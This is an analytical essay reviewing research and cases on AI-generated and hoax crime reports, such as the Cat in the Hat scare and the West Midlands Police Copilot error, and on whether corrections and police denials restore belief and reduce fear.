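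No one knows how much trust the kneeling pictures destroyed. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that only three of the 112 fakes they examined could reduce trust in the police. Two were kneeling pictures, one of which had almost 160,000 views on X, and the third was a video of a soldier berating a policeman for failing to stop crime by "invaders". The researchers found that the conditions for an effect existed, but they did not measure one. To support the idea that attitudes change gradually, they rely partly on research into how tabloid newspapers affected English views of the European Union, but newspaper readers see their paper's message far more often than most people see these pictures. People who share the pictures probably already distrusted the police.

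CREST distinguishes acute effects, which follow a particular event, from chronic effects, which build up through repeated exposure and are harder to estimate. A picture that recirculates a year after fact-checkers exposed it fits the chronic category. CREST also used claims of two-tier policing after Southport as a case study in Russian influence. Russian operators look for grievances that are already circulating, so it is difficult to say how much of the resulting distrust they caused.

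### When people stop believing reports of any kind

The experimental evidence is better for general scepticism than for either of the other losses. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) asked 2,735 Americans in two experiments to rate the accuracy of headlines. The share of false headlines ranged from 17% to 83% across participants. Those who saw more false headlines trusted the news less.

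But participants didn't rate the headlines as any less accurate, and they were no better or worse at telling true ones from false ones, though they became more overconfident in their ability to do so. People can evidently lose trust in the news in general and still believe a particular story. For example, a resident who has seen a dozen false alerts may say that local news is unreliable and still lock the door when the next alert arrives.

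Efforts to protect people from false news can make them doubt true claims, which the false news itself did not do. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed mock Facebook posts to 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Different groups saw fact checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation, each in a standard or reworked version, and were compared with a control group. Participants then rated the accuracy of true and false claims.

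In the United States, fact checks that stressed who had made a false claim lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 points and of true ones by 0.11, a reasonable tradeoff. Ordinary news coverage of misinformation did worse, lowering them by 0.14 and 0.13, and in Poland it left people less able to tell true from false. The reworked versions were no better overall. Fact checks that focused on the claim instead of the person who made it clearly reduced belief in true claims among Poles, but not among Americans.

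None of the effects was statistically significant in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger. Most of the messages had no measurable effect on trust in institutions in any of the three places, and the effects on belief had disappeared when the researchers followed up with the Americans a week later. One warning about fake crime alerts is therefore unlikely to make a town's residents cynical, but the experiment can't show whether a warning every fortnight would.

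A newer experiment found, more encouragingly, that teaching people about misinformation did not lower their average belief in true claims. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught some of their 749 American participants the persuasion tactics that false claims tend to share, such as appeals to fear and hints of conspiracy. Some of those taught also read a reminder that persuasive language does not make a claim false. All participants then rated how much they believed true claims and AI-written false ones on a seven-point scale. Average belief in the true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in every group, with or without the lesson.

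The lesson did not cause the harm that Hoes and colleagues found, but its benefit was modest. The gap between people's ratings of true and false claims grew by 0.23 points overall, which could be due to chance. For claims about unfamiliar topics, it grew by 0.42 points, which was statistically significant. An invented killing is unfamiliar by nature, so the second figure is the relevant one if the result holds for crime.

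Crime reports might be a harder test, though, because a genuine appeal about a killer on the run is frightening too. When Guo and colleagues taught one language model the tactics without the reminder, it lowered its ratings of true claims but not of false ones, a mistake the human participants did not make.

Labels on AI content seem to have narrower effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a label made people rate a text about a policy as less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy, but did not significantly change their general concern about online misinformation. A label on a scanner alert might similarly make people doubt that alert without making them suspicious of everything else, including true alerts.

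### Genuine appeals among the hoaxes

General scepticism could do the most practical harm in local Facebook groups, because people also use them to look for missing relatives and witnesses. In one of the copy-and-paste hoaxes in these groups, a carer and her husband had supposedly shot an 89-year-old woman and gone on the run. The supposed location was Southport, Norwich, Luton or Doncaster, depending on the group. Full Fact's *Posts about ‘homicide suspects’ on the run are hoaxes* reports that six police forces confirmed they were not investigating any such case. Full Fact warns that hoaxes can overwhelm a group until people ignore genuine posts or dismiss them as false. This is plausible, but Full Fact does not report measuring this effect.

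In the experiment by Altay and colleagues, people who saw mostly false headlines still judged each one on its merits, which gives some grounds for hope. However, the researchers had asked them to rate every headline. Members of a Facebook group can scroll past posts, mute the group or leave it, and someone who has left will not see the group's appeal to find a missing child. The loss of trust would matter even if everyone who stayed judged each post well.

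Whether to warn a group's members about hoaxes depends on what share of the posts are hoaxes. Suppose a warning makes readers 30 percentage points less likely to believe a hoax and 10 points less likely to believe a genuine appeal, roughly the ratio for the American fact checks that stressed the source. If 10 posts in 100 are hoaxes, someone who reads them all will believe three fewer hoaxes and nine fewer genuine appeals. The two reductions are equal when a quarter of the posts are hoaxes. Hoes and colleagues make the same point about news in general, most of which is true.

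When most posts in a group are fake, doubting a new one is good judgement. It would be odd to blame a warning about hoaxes for that doubt, since the hoaxes made the group unreliable. A warning about a specific hoax, or the phrases it uses, should also do less harm to genuine appeals than a general warning to trust nothing.

### When the police publish machine errors themselves

Police forces have also lost credibility by relying on false machine output and then misstating its source. In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham, on the advice of West Midlands Police, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. The force's intelligence report mentioned a past match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told members of parliament that his force did not use AI and attributed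 the mistake to a web search. In January 2026 he wrote to them that the error had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite the affair as a case in which chatbot output contributed to a poor decision by senior officials. The police inspectorate found other faults in the force's work, including exaggerated claims about Maccabi's supporters, and judged that officers had favoured evidence for their preferred conclusion. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired within days.

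The invented match was a small part of the case for the ban, and a correct report might have led to the same decision. What Guildford told parliament probably did more damage, because it gave people a reason to doubt the force's word as well as its competence. Some critics of the ban already accused the police of giving way to local hostility towards Israelis. The Spiked columnist had taken the same force's explanation of the 2024 gathering as an admission, and the force also has to answer false stories about Birmingham, such as the picture of men with axes in a hospital.

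A police department in Westbrook, Maine, made a similar mistake on a much smaller scale in the summer of 2025. It posted a photograph of seized drugs on Facebook, where people noticed garbled lettering on the packaging and said AI had made the picture. The department denied this, then discovered that an officer had used ChatGPT to add the department's badge to a real photograph and that the software had altered other parts of the image. The department apologised and invited reporters to see the drugs.

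In Westbrook the drugs were real, and whoever wrote the police denial seems to have believed it. But members of the public had judged the picture correctly, and the police told them they were wrong. Even residents who think their police are honest now have reason to expect an occasional mistaken denial. If the trusting resident in the table put the chance of a mistaken denial at 10% rather than 1%, a denial would reduce their belief in a killing to 9% instead of 1%, so they would still mostly accept the denial.

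This reasoning has a limit. A spokesperson who denies that AI altered a photograph has to know what every officer did with it before it was posted on Facebook, whereas police can deny a killing by establishing that there is no body and no victim, which is part of their ordinary work. A fair-minded resident could therefore distrust what they say about software and still believe what they say about murder. No survey seems to have measured trust in either place before and after, so the number of residents who draw that distinction is unknown.

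### Could fakes send people back to trusted outlets?

False stories might also make reliable sources more valuable, because people would have more reason to buy a newspaper that sends reporters to check. Thorson (2024), in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, found some support for this in two experiments. People who read news coverage of misinformation came to trust news on social media less and print news more. Thorson also analysed such coverage and found that most of it blamed social media, which may have given readers a reason to prefer newspapers.

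This seems to conflict with the fall in trust that Altay and colleagues found, but Thorson's participants read about false news, with a culprit named, while Altay's saw the false news itself and rated "the news" as a whole. The effect of an invented killing on trust in a local paper may therefore depend on how people learn that it was invented. The paper could gain trust if it exposes the story. If people learn from a police statement about "a news site", they may not distinguish the paper from the impostor, particularly when the impostor has copied the paper's appearance.

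*Misinformation in action* combined Americans' browsing records with repeated surveys and found that exposure to fake news was associated with lower trust in mainstream media among supporters of both parties. Among moderates and conservatives, it was also associated with higher confidence in political institutions, apparently because their side was in power. These are only correlations, but an invented crime story that suits the government's message might likewise raise trust in the authorities.

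Readers can only go back to an outlet they trust, and Britons report trusting few. In a YouGov survey for Full Fact's *A system under strain* (2026), government department websites were the only institutions asked about that more adults trusted than distrusted to provide accurate information. Four in five adults were concerned about political misinformation, and 48% of those said it had affected their trust in political institutions. The 48% figure relies on people's own judgment of what affected their trust, and it concerns politics rather than crime.

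The viewers who asked The Denver Post about the invented murder in Littleton behaved much as the optimists predict. They complained that the paper had missed the story or was covering it up, but they still expected it to report a real murder. Readers can check a story this way only if their town has a newsroom with someone free to make the calls. Where a company has bought the old local title and filled it with AI-written text, readers who return to it may find the invented murder there too.

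## Does a correction undo the false belief and the fear?

A correction is most likely to reassure a resident who has read the false story, reads the correction and has no particular reason to distrust whoever issued it. Even that resident may still think of the shop as the place where a man died. Psychologists have studied corrections since the 1970s, mostly using stories about fires, crashes and politicians, and they know far more about how corrections affect beliefs than about how they affect fear.

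### The warehouse fire

*Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992) reports the best-known experiment on the continued influence effect, though most researchers cite a longer paper from 1994. Johnson and Seifert gave 64 University of Michigan students a booklet of 13 short messages from the investigation of a warehouse fire and told them not to turn back. Two groups read in the fifth message that a closet had held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. A later message corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. A third group read from the start that the closet was empty, so all three groups finished the booklet with the same facts.

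After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions and why an insurer might refuse to pay. Those who had read about the paint and gas mentioned these materials significantly more often than those who hadn't. Forgetting the correction may not explain this, because in earlier studies that Johnson and Seifert cite, people who kept using withdrawn information could still report the withdrawal when researchers asked about it directly.

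One correction group read the correction in the message right after the false claim and the other read it near the end of the booklet, but the immediate correction worked no better than the late one. Psychologists had suspected that people draw conclusions from a false claim before the correction arrives and then fail to correct them all. If that were the whole explanation, the immediate correction should have worked better, because it left almost no time to draw conclusions. People must also be drawing new conclusions from the false claim after they read the correction.

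Johnson and Seifert also tested two wordings of the correction. A flat statement that there were no paint cans or gas cylinders seemed to reduce the false information's influence slightly more than a sentence that mentioned them in passing while saying the closet was empty, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, police would do better to write "there was no killing" than "reports of a killing on Main Street are inaccurate".

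In 2022 the psychologist Saoirse Connor Desai of the University of New South Wales and a co-author still described a fictional report of this kind as the typical way to measure the effect, and gave a warehouse fire as their example. A good deal of what psychologists know about corrections therefore comes from people reading about fictional events that they have no reason to care about.

### Why a false claim survives its correction

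Of the explanations that Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012), in *Misinformation and Its Correction*, review, two lead to different predictions about invented crimes.

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap. People build a mental picture of an event in which each part explains another, and the gas cylinders explained why the warehouse exploded. Without them, the explosion has no cause. People seem to prefer a wrong picture to an incomplete one, so they keep the cylinders in it. If so, discredited information should have more influence when it explains other parts of the account than when it is only mentioned. Johnson and Seifert tested this prediction in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*.

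Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Joe Apai, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Piecing Together the Flight 370 Narrative*, say that an alibi alone may not shift people's belief in a suspect's guilt, but an alibi together with another suspect reduces it significantly. The false name in Southport closely resembles the first case, since the police rejected it before anyone could publish the right one.

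The other explanation is a failure of retrieval. Both the story and the correction are in memory, but the story is vivid and comes to mind by itself, while the correction takes some effort to recall. The correction may be stored as little more than a note that the story is false, and people can lose the connection between the two. A resident who walks past the shop at night remembers the shooting first, and either remembers the police statement a few seconds later or doesn't remember it at all.

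### When the correction is that nothing happened

A police denial of an invented killing differs from the corrections in most of these experiments. The closet correction retracted the cause of a fire, but the fire had still happened. A denial offers no other culprit, but none is needed because it retracts the whole crime.

| Correction | What it leaves unexplained | What it gives people to remember instead |
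|---|---|---|
| The closet was empty | The explosions | Nothing |
| This man is not the killer | Who the killer is | Nothing |
| The killer is someone else | Nothing | Another suspect |
| The shooting was in another county | Nothing | A real shooting, further away |
| There was no shooting | Only why the story appeared | Nothing |
| There was no shooting, and the app misheard an officer | Nothing | The mishearing |

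On the gap account, "there was no shooting" should be one of the easier corrections to accept, because a resident's picture of the town is complete without the killing. Neighbours may still wonder about police cars they saw, and people may wonder why anyone would publish such a report. An explanation of the error, like the one the sheriff's office published after the false alert about Mount Vernon Elementary, answers these questions.

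Under the retrieval account, by contrast, a bare denial should work on the day and then wear off. It only tags the story as "not true", and with no details of its own, that tag should be easier to forget than a story about a gunman, a victim and a street. An explanation should help here too, but for a different reason. A misheard radio call is itself a small story, so people may remember it.

The two accounts therefore differ on the bare denial but lead to the same practical advice. Alerts that put a real shooting in the wrong town, like the one in Columbia, Missouri, should be the easiest to correct, provided the police know where it happened.

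### How much survives on average

A useful measure of a correction is the share of the original effect that outlives it:

share surviving = (*C* − *N*) ÷ (*U* − *N*)

*N* is the average answer among people who never saw the false claim, *U* is the average among people who saw it without a correction, and *C* is the average among people who saw both. The result is 0 if the correction removes all of the claim's effect and 1 if it removes none.

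In *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants to measure how much of misinformation's effect remains after a correction. Corrections did not entirely remove the effect, but the remainder was small, a correlation of 0.05 (reported as −0.05 because of how they scored it). If corrections worked perfectly, chance would produce a remainder at least that large about once in 22 attempts, so the evidence that any effect survives on average is not overwhelming.

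If half of the people who never saw a false story score above some point on a scale of how dangerous the town seems, then with a correlation of 0.05, about 54% of the people who saw both the story and the correction would score above it. This assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. In the illustrative town, where 6,000 adults saw the report, that is about 240 extra people if the correction reached all of them.

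In Johnson and Seifert's warehouse experiment, the test statistic for mentions of the paint and gas converts to a correlation of about 0.46, which gives 85% instead of 54% by the same calculation. The fire story makes the false cause unusually hard to give up, because the explosions and toxic fumes still need explaining. People who quote this experiment as typical probably exaggerate how badly corrections work.

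An average of 0.05 can also hide corrections that fail badly alongside others that work completely. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, when they suited the audience's worldview and when they came from the source of the misinformation. They worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had met it several times and when the correction came late. This suggests that, for an invented killing, a retraction by the app or website that ran the story would work better than a police statement alone. The finding on delay seems to contradict the warehouse experiment, but the delay in that experiment lasted only as long as it took to read a few more messages. Bridgeton's police, by comparison, replied two or three days after the story appeared.

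*Fact-Checking* (2020), a meta-analysis limited to politics, measured how far fact-checks move beliefs. On average, they made beliefs more accurate by 0.29 standard deviations, which means that about 61% of people who read a fact-check would hold more accurate beliefs than the median person who read none. Fact-checks had less effect when they refuted only part of a claim or used a "truth scale", a graphic that grades a claim from true to false. A police denial of an invented killing can avoid both problems, since it can reject the whole claim in a sentence.

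Walter and Murphy, in *How to Unring the Bell*, found that corrections had a moderate effect on belief. Rebuttals after people had seen the misinformation worked better than warnings beforehand, which is useful for police, who can only respond once a story is out. But real-world misinformation was harder to correct than misinformation invented for a study. An invented killing on a news app is real-world misinformation, so the laboratory figures may overstate how well a correction would work.

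Researchers still disagree about whether corrections work at all in some fields. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled corrections of false claims about science and found no clear average benefit. Butler and colleagues objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended their approach in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Their analysis had combined several kinds of experiment, including studies of debunking and of the continued influence effect. How to combine them matters because the results depend on the comparison group. A correction will usually look effective when corrected people are compared with people who heard the claim but no correction, but the same correction can look like a failure when they are compared with people who never heard the claim.

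### A correction about crime rates

In the closest test on crime, *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues studied corrections to Donald Trump's claim, in his 2016 Republican convention speech, that violence was rising in America. In September 2016 they gave one group of Americans an article on birdwatching and other groups a news report of the speech. Some versions of the report added that violent crime had fallen for years and that the homicide rate in 2015 was half that of 1991. Others also quoted Trump's campaign chairman, who rejected the figures and, in one version, accused the FBI of political bias.

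Participants then rated how crime had changed over ten years on a five-point scale, with higher scores meaning a bigger perceived increase. These averages are from the smaller of the two samples, in which about 990 people supported one of the two main candidates.

| Article | Trump supporters | Clinton supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Birdwatching | 4.17 | 3.64 |
| Speech | 4.17 | 3.30 |
| Speech and fact-check | 3.31 | 2.70 |
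| Speech, fact-check and rejection | 3.62 | 2.90 |
| Speech, fact-check, rejection and attack on the FBI | 3.65 | 2.52 |

The fact-check shifted beliefs on both sides by more than half a point, and most of the change remained when a campaign official attacked the fact-check. Trump's supporters ended up with more accurate beliefs than if they had read about birds instead. The report of the speech alone did not raise their score, presumably because they already thought crime was rising.

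Their opinion of Trump did not change. People often cite this as evidence that corrections alter beliefs but not attitudes. That is fair for attitudes toward candidates, but it provides little evidence about fear. A voter can learn that crime has fallen and still prefer Trump for other reasons. Fear of a gunman has fewer other reasons behind it, and learning that there is no gunman removes the main one.

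Trump's supporters rated the accuracy of federal crime statistics lower after the fact-check than after the uncorrected speech, at an average of 2.7 rather than 3.0 on a four-point scale. They used the figures to revise their beliefs even though they trusted them less. A town's residents might similarly accept a police denial and resent it.

The experiment concerned a national trend that people had believed in for years. A report of an invented killing creates a new belief about one event, and no party's supporters have to defend that belief unless the story blames a group they already dislike.

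### Fake confessions and fake witnesses

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) moved closer to fabricated crime by using deepfakes, AI-made videos that seem to show someone doing or saying something they never did. They showed Americans a video of a fictional official, John Carter, secretly filmed in a bar as he admitted taking a bribe. Some viewers saw an actor and others saw a deepfake with the same script. Before the video, some read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and some read a specific warning that this video was one. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

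The table shows the share of viewers in the second experiment (275 participants) who judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake confession | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real confession | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Confession hidden by noise | 10.4% | – | – |

The specific warning left (47.1 − 10.4) ÷ (86.5 − 10.4), or 48%, of the video's influence intact. Much of what remained came from people who accepted the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 viewers who saw the warning agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. Viewers who had seen the warning also thought him less fit for public office than the control group did. A third experiment, in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat, showed a similar pattern.

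The general warning lowered people's ratings of Carter's guilt, but it did not make them more likely to call the video a deepfake. The AI notice under the Bridgeton story was a similar warning, so it could have made readers a little less sure of the murder without persuading them that the article was false.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run in which a woman suffered a head injury and broken ribs. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness who said the driver was a local politician. A warning lowered belief in the politician's guilt, but viewers who had been warned still thought him guiltier than people who never saw the video.

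In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The video still influenced viewers who received the warning and heard about the convictions about half as much as it influenced unwarned viewers who were told the witness was a doctor. The researchers explain this remaining influence by the gap account, since viewers still needed to know who was driving to make sense of the crash, and the deepfake had supplied the only name.

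These results are discouraging for corrections, but a police denial can settle a question that a deepfake warning leaves open. Learning that a confession is fake removes the evidence without showing that the man is innocent, so the sensible answer becomes "impossible to say", which is how both teams labelled the middle of their scales. If police say that there was no killing, that settles the question. A label identifying an article as AI-written is like the deepfake warning, because software can also write up a real murder. Only the label, not the denial, has had this kind of test.

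The fictional setting may also have inflated the effect. Viewers knew nothing about John Carter except that an experimenter had shown them a film of him confessing. Some may have judged him as they would a character in a thriller, whose guilt doesn't depend on whether the film is real. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, though nothing in the viewers' written explanations suggested it. Both teams also put the warning before the video, whereas a resident normally sees the crime report first.

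### Does the feeling go when the belief does?

A false report of a shocking murder may be no harder to correct than a duller false story, at least as far as belief goes. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Apai tested whether upsetting misinformation is harder to correct, using stories about a fictitious plane crash. Participants first read that the cause was either a terrorist attack or bad weather, and later that it was a faulty fuel tank. The stories affected how participants said they felt, but the terrorism and weather explanations had about the same lingering influence after the correction.

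The experiments tested whether emotion protects a false belief, but not whether the emotion fades once the belief is gone. Participants also had a real crash to be upset about, whatever its cause, and a new explanation for it, the fuel tank. Denying an invented killing leaves people with no real event to be upset about and gives them no new explanation.

The strongest reason to expect feelings to outlast a correction comes from research on politics. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson, 2016) found in three experiments that negative information about a politician continued to lower people's opinion even when it was immediately discredited. Thorson's dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2014), reports that this happens even when people fully believe the correction, and describes two ways it can happen. In an affective echo, the negative information makes a stronger impression than the correction,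 and people are largely unaware of the effect. In a cognitive echo, people reason that the claim was false but that its existence makes other negative claims more likely to be true.

An invented killing could leave both kinds of echo. A resident might accept that there was no shooting and still feel uneasy at the corner where the story placed it. Or the resident might think that nobody would have believed such a story about a safe town, so there must be some truth in it. Thorson found cognitive echoes more often when the falsehood fit a person's existing views. The second reaction is therefore most likely in someone who already thought the town was getting worse or disliked the group the story blamed.

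Some of the harm from AI-made videos also seems to remain after a correction. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in *Communication Research* in which deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they depicted, and ordinary fact-checks did not fully restore it.

Fear differs from a reputation, though, because it is a response to danger rather than a judgement of a person. People who learn that a snake in the grass was a hose usually stop being afraid, although their heart may take a minute to slow down. Philippe and Ouss's French survey data suggest that this kind of fear is short-lived, since the insecurity that followed heavy crime coverage faded within a day or so without any correction. If so, there would be little fear left for a denial to remove two days later, and the police might take credit for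 a calm that was coming anyway. Concern about crime could last longer. In Italy, it took months to fall after people stopped seeing so many crime stories.

People may also keep up a habit they started out of fear. A parent who began driving a child to school on the day of a false alert may carry on because it is convenient. Researchers who surveyed only behaviour would count this parent as still afraid.

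### Reassurance in person

Officials can also talk to people in person. In late 2018, the municipality of Lo Barnechea in Santiago, Chile, set up a stand in a shopping centre where police officers and local officials talked to passers-by about preventing crime and handed out leaflets with tips and facts about crime in the area. They were there on 33 days, for a little over an hour at a time, and spoke to about 2,800 people. *The fear-increasing and fear-decreasing effects of a pilot policy* (Benavente and Goya, 2023) evaluated the stand.

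The researchers could not randomly assign shoppers to stop at the stand or stay away. Instead, as in the Italian television study, they compared changes in places with and without the programme. Interviewers questioned 200 people at the centre before the programme and 200 after it, and did the same at another shopping centre 700 metres away.

People came to feel safer around the centre with the stand, both in general and after dark, by almost 0.3 points on a four-point scale. How safe they felt in their own neighbourhoods did not measurably change. The gain after dark came from people who worked at the centre, whose rating rose by half a point, but the sample included so few workers that this rise could be due to chance.

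People who had spoken to the team felt less safe than those who had not, by almost half a point. Among workers the gap was between 1.3 and 1.8 points, which is very large on a scale from 1 to 4. But that comparison involves only 25 workers, and the published averages imply that only four of them had talked to anyone at the stand. Frightened people may also be more likely to approach a police officer, so the comparison is not good evidence that talking to the police frightens people.

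Benavente and Goya's explanation is that talking about crime made people more nervous, while the presence of officers reduced crime, and news of this spread among the workers. Their surveys give some support to the claim that officers reduced crime. The share of people who had suffered a crime near the centre fell by about four percentage points, although this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Opinions of the police did not change.

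If they are right, the programme offers little hope for towns with an invented killing, because its benefit came from a fall in real crime, and police can't reduce a crime that never took place. A patrol outside the shop might even suggest that the story was true. However, the team in Lo Barnechea advised people on how to avoid becoming victims, which implies a danger. An officer who says that the killing did not happen is telling people that a danger isn't real, and that could have the opposite effect.

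The Chilean result suggests caution about how police announce a denial. If some people become nervous whenever an officer talks to them about crime, a denial sent to the whole town may needlessly worry a few of the many people who never saw the story.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have shown people a report of an invented crime in their own area, corrected it, and then measured their fear. The closest studies each did only part of this. Nyhan and colleagues corrected a claim about crime but did not measure fear. Clark and Lewandowsky used fabricated evidence, but the crime was a bribe that threatened nobody. Benavente and Goya measured fear but had no false report to correct.

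A suitable experiment would recruit people from several towns and assign them at random to one of five groups.

| Group | What its members read |
|---|---|
| No crime | Ordinary local news |
| Story only | A report of a killing in their town |
| Bare denial | The report, then a police statement that it did not happen |
| Explained denial | The report, then the same statement with an account of the error |
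| Denial only | The police statement without the report |

All participants would rate their fear before being asked whether they believed the story, since a question about belief might remind them of the correction. They would then estimate their own risk and say whether they thought crime was rising locally and nationally and whether they planned to avoid the place. Researchers would repeat the questions a week later.

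The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a leftover effect as small as Walter and Tukachinsky's average. With five groups, that is 7,850 people, more than took part in all 32 studies Walter and Tukachinsky pooled. If the researchers cared only about effects twice that size, they would need a quarter as many people.

The harder problem is that researchers can't ethically tell residents that someone has killed a neighbour and leave them to believe it for a week. They could let the story-only group answer the first questions and then show its members the denial within minutes. This would measure how much fear the story causes and how much each denial removes that day. It would not show how fast the fear fades if nobody corrects it, so researchers may have to rely on the French data for that. Setting the story in an imaginary town would avoid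 the ethical problem, but few people would then fear for their own safety.

The week-long follow-up would help distinguish between the two explanations of continued influence. If the gap account is right, the bare denial should work almost completely and keep working. If the retrieval account is right, the bare denial should work on the first day and weaken by the seventh, while the explained denial holds up better. It is also possible that after a week hardly anyone believes the killing happened, but people still feel less safe than the group that read ordinary news. Neither account would explain that result very well, and it would look much more like Thorson's affective echo.

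## Do police denials reach and convince the people who saw the story?

Everyone in an experiment's corrected group reads the correction, but a police force has no list of the people who read a false story. If a share *r* of believers see the denial and a share *c* of those accept it, the number who go on believing is

*R* = *B* × (1 − *r* × *c*)

Suppose that 40% of the illustrative town's 3,000 believers see the denial and 80% of those accept it. Then 2,040 people would still believe the killing happened. If everyone who saw the denial accepted it, 1,800 would still believe. If the denial reached 80% of believers and 80% of those accepted it, 1,080 would. But if residents distrust the police and only 20% of those who see the denial accept it, 2,520 would still believe even if it reached 80% of them. Nobody has measured either share for an invented crime, so these percentages are assumptions.

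### The head start

*The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that true ones took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Most true stories don't correct anything, so this doesn't prove that corrections can't catch up, though people often cite it as proof. *Hoaxy* (2016), by Shao and colleagues, tracked fact-checks and found that people shared them some 10 to 20 hours later than the misinformation. Guess, Nyhan and Reifler studied Americans' browsing during the 2016 election and found that readers of a dubious article hardly ever went on to read a fact-check of it.

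A police denial may reach people more easily in a town than across a country. A few Facebook groups, a radio station and a school's mailing list reach a good part of the town's population, and people who have just heard about a murder on their street have a strong reason to look for news of it.

Platforms can attach a correction to the false post. On X, volunteers write "community notes", which appear under a post once enough contributors who usually disagree with each other have rated the note helpful. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied about 40,000 posts in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They estimated that reposts fell by almost half after a note appeared, compared with similar posts without one, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life. This implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposting happens before the note arrives.

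X also notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later gets a note, but not people who only read it, even if they believed it. Notes may be even rarer on stories about small towns, since few contributors would know whether a man died outside a shop in Bridgeton.

Scanner apps know which phones they alerted, so they could easily send a retraction to the same people. CrimeRadar instead removes the report, which does nothing about a notification that people have already read or passed on. Someone who checks the app later finds no shooting on the map and can't tell whether the company withdrew the report or it expired. The police then correct the error on Facebook, where their followers may not be the people who have the app. Companies have a reason not to send retractions, because each one would show every user in town that the product had failed.

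### The Cat in the Hat

In August 2026 the Irish police had to deny that the Cat in the Hat, the Dr Seuss children's book character, was prowling around people's homes. Cork Safety Alerts' *Fact Check* traces the scare to 30 June, when a TikTok user called Daletok put a disturbing caption on a scene from the 2003 film starring Mike Myers as the Cat. The post got more than 4.4 million views in a week. Other people then used AI to make new scenes in which the Cat behaved like a horror-film monster, often in the style of doorbell or police camera footage. Tutorials on TikTok showed how to make them in one click.

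The joke turned into a local crime report in County Wexford in the week of 17 August. O'Shea (2026), in *"Cat in the Hat" is not hiding out in Co Wexford*, describes a father's post that said his child had seen a man dressed as the Cat "with a scary face". He said he had told the gardaí (Irish police) and advised people to lock their doors. A few hours later he posted that his sister had seen the "stalker in the costume" go past her house. Claims followed from Tipperary, Wicklow, Limerick and Dublin, mostly backed by Snapchat screenshots.

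Some of the images showed the figure chasing residents with a knife or looking through their windows, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Cat in the Hat’ stalking Wexford residents is AI-generated, gardaí say*. A mock article in the style of the tabloid The Sun placed him in Wexford, Curracloe and Enniscorthy. Someone in a Facebook group for the town of Gorey wrote that they were "just a bit concerned" and asked whether anyone knew what was going on.

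The gardaí in Wexford responded on Facebook, and South East Radio had published *Gardai Say Cat In The Hat Photos In Wexford Are AI Generated* by 10:41 a.m. on 20 August. The Facebook post attributed the scare to "an AI prompt that places the character into images/videos of familiar places" and said the Cat "was not in your driveway while you were out" and was not hiding in Curracloe.

This denial came quickly and explained the error, which should make it easier to remember. But the explanation covered only the pictures. The father had also written that his child and his sister saw someone walk past a house, which AI-generated pictures don't explain. Perhaps somebody was wearing a costume, or the child had seen the videos and mistaken a stranger for the Cat. A family that was sure of what it saw had no particular reason to change its mind.

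The joking denial probably reached many more people than a plain statement that gardaí had received no credible reports would have. Newspapers and legal news sites quoted the line about the driveway, as did Mathrubhumi, a news outlet in India. But a joke can make a frightened person feel foolish for asking, and the police could hardly have joked if the story had included a dead child.

Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, says that the denial did little to stop the videos, though it gives no figures. By 25 August there had been supposed sightings in Sheffield, Manchester, Newcastle, Leeds, Cardiff, Blackpool and other places in England and Wales. A post in the style of a police announcement from "Yorkshire Police", a force that doesn't exist, said that officers were looking into a "suspicious figure" near Meadowhall, a shopping centre in Sheffield. South Yorkshire Police, the real force, replied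 that it had no reports of a cat in a hat there and did not have a new account or a new logo.

Fake police statements undermine police denials more than fake cats do, because they make people doubt real police statements. On the day the gardaí in Wexford posted their denial, Cork Safety Alerts warned readers that a "Garda statement" in circulation was an AI fake and that the force had issued no warning or appeal about the trend. A careful reader of that fact-check who then saw a garda post joking about a Dr Seuss character might well have taken it for another fake.

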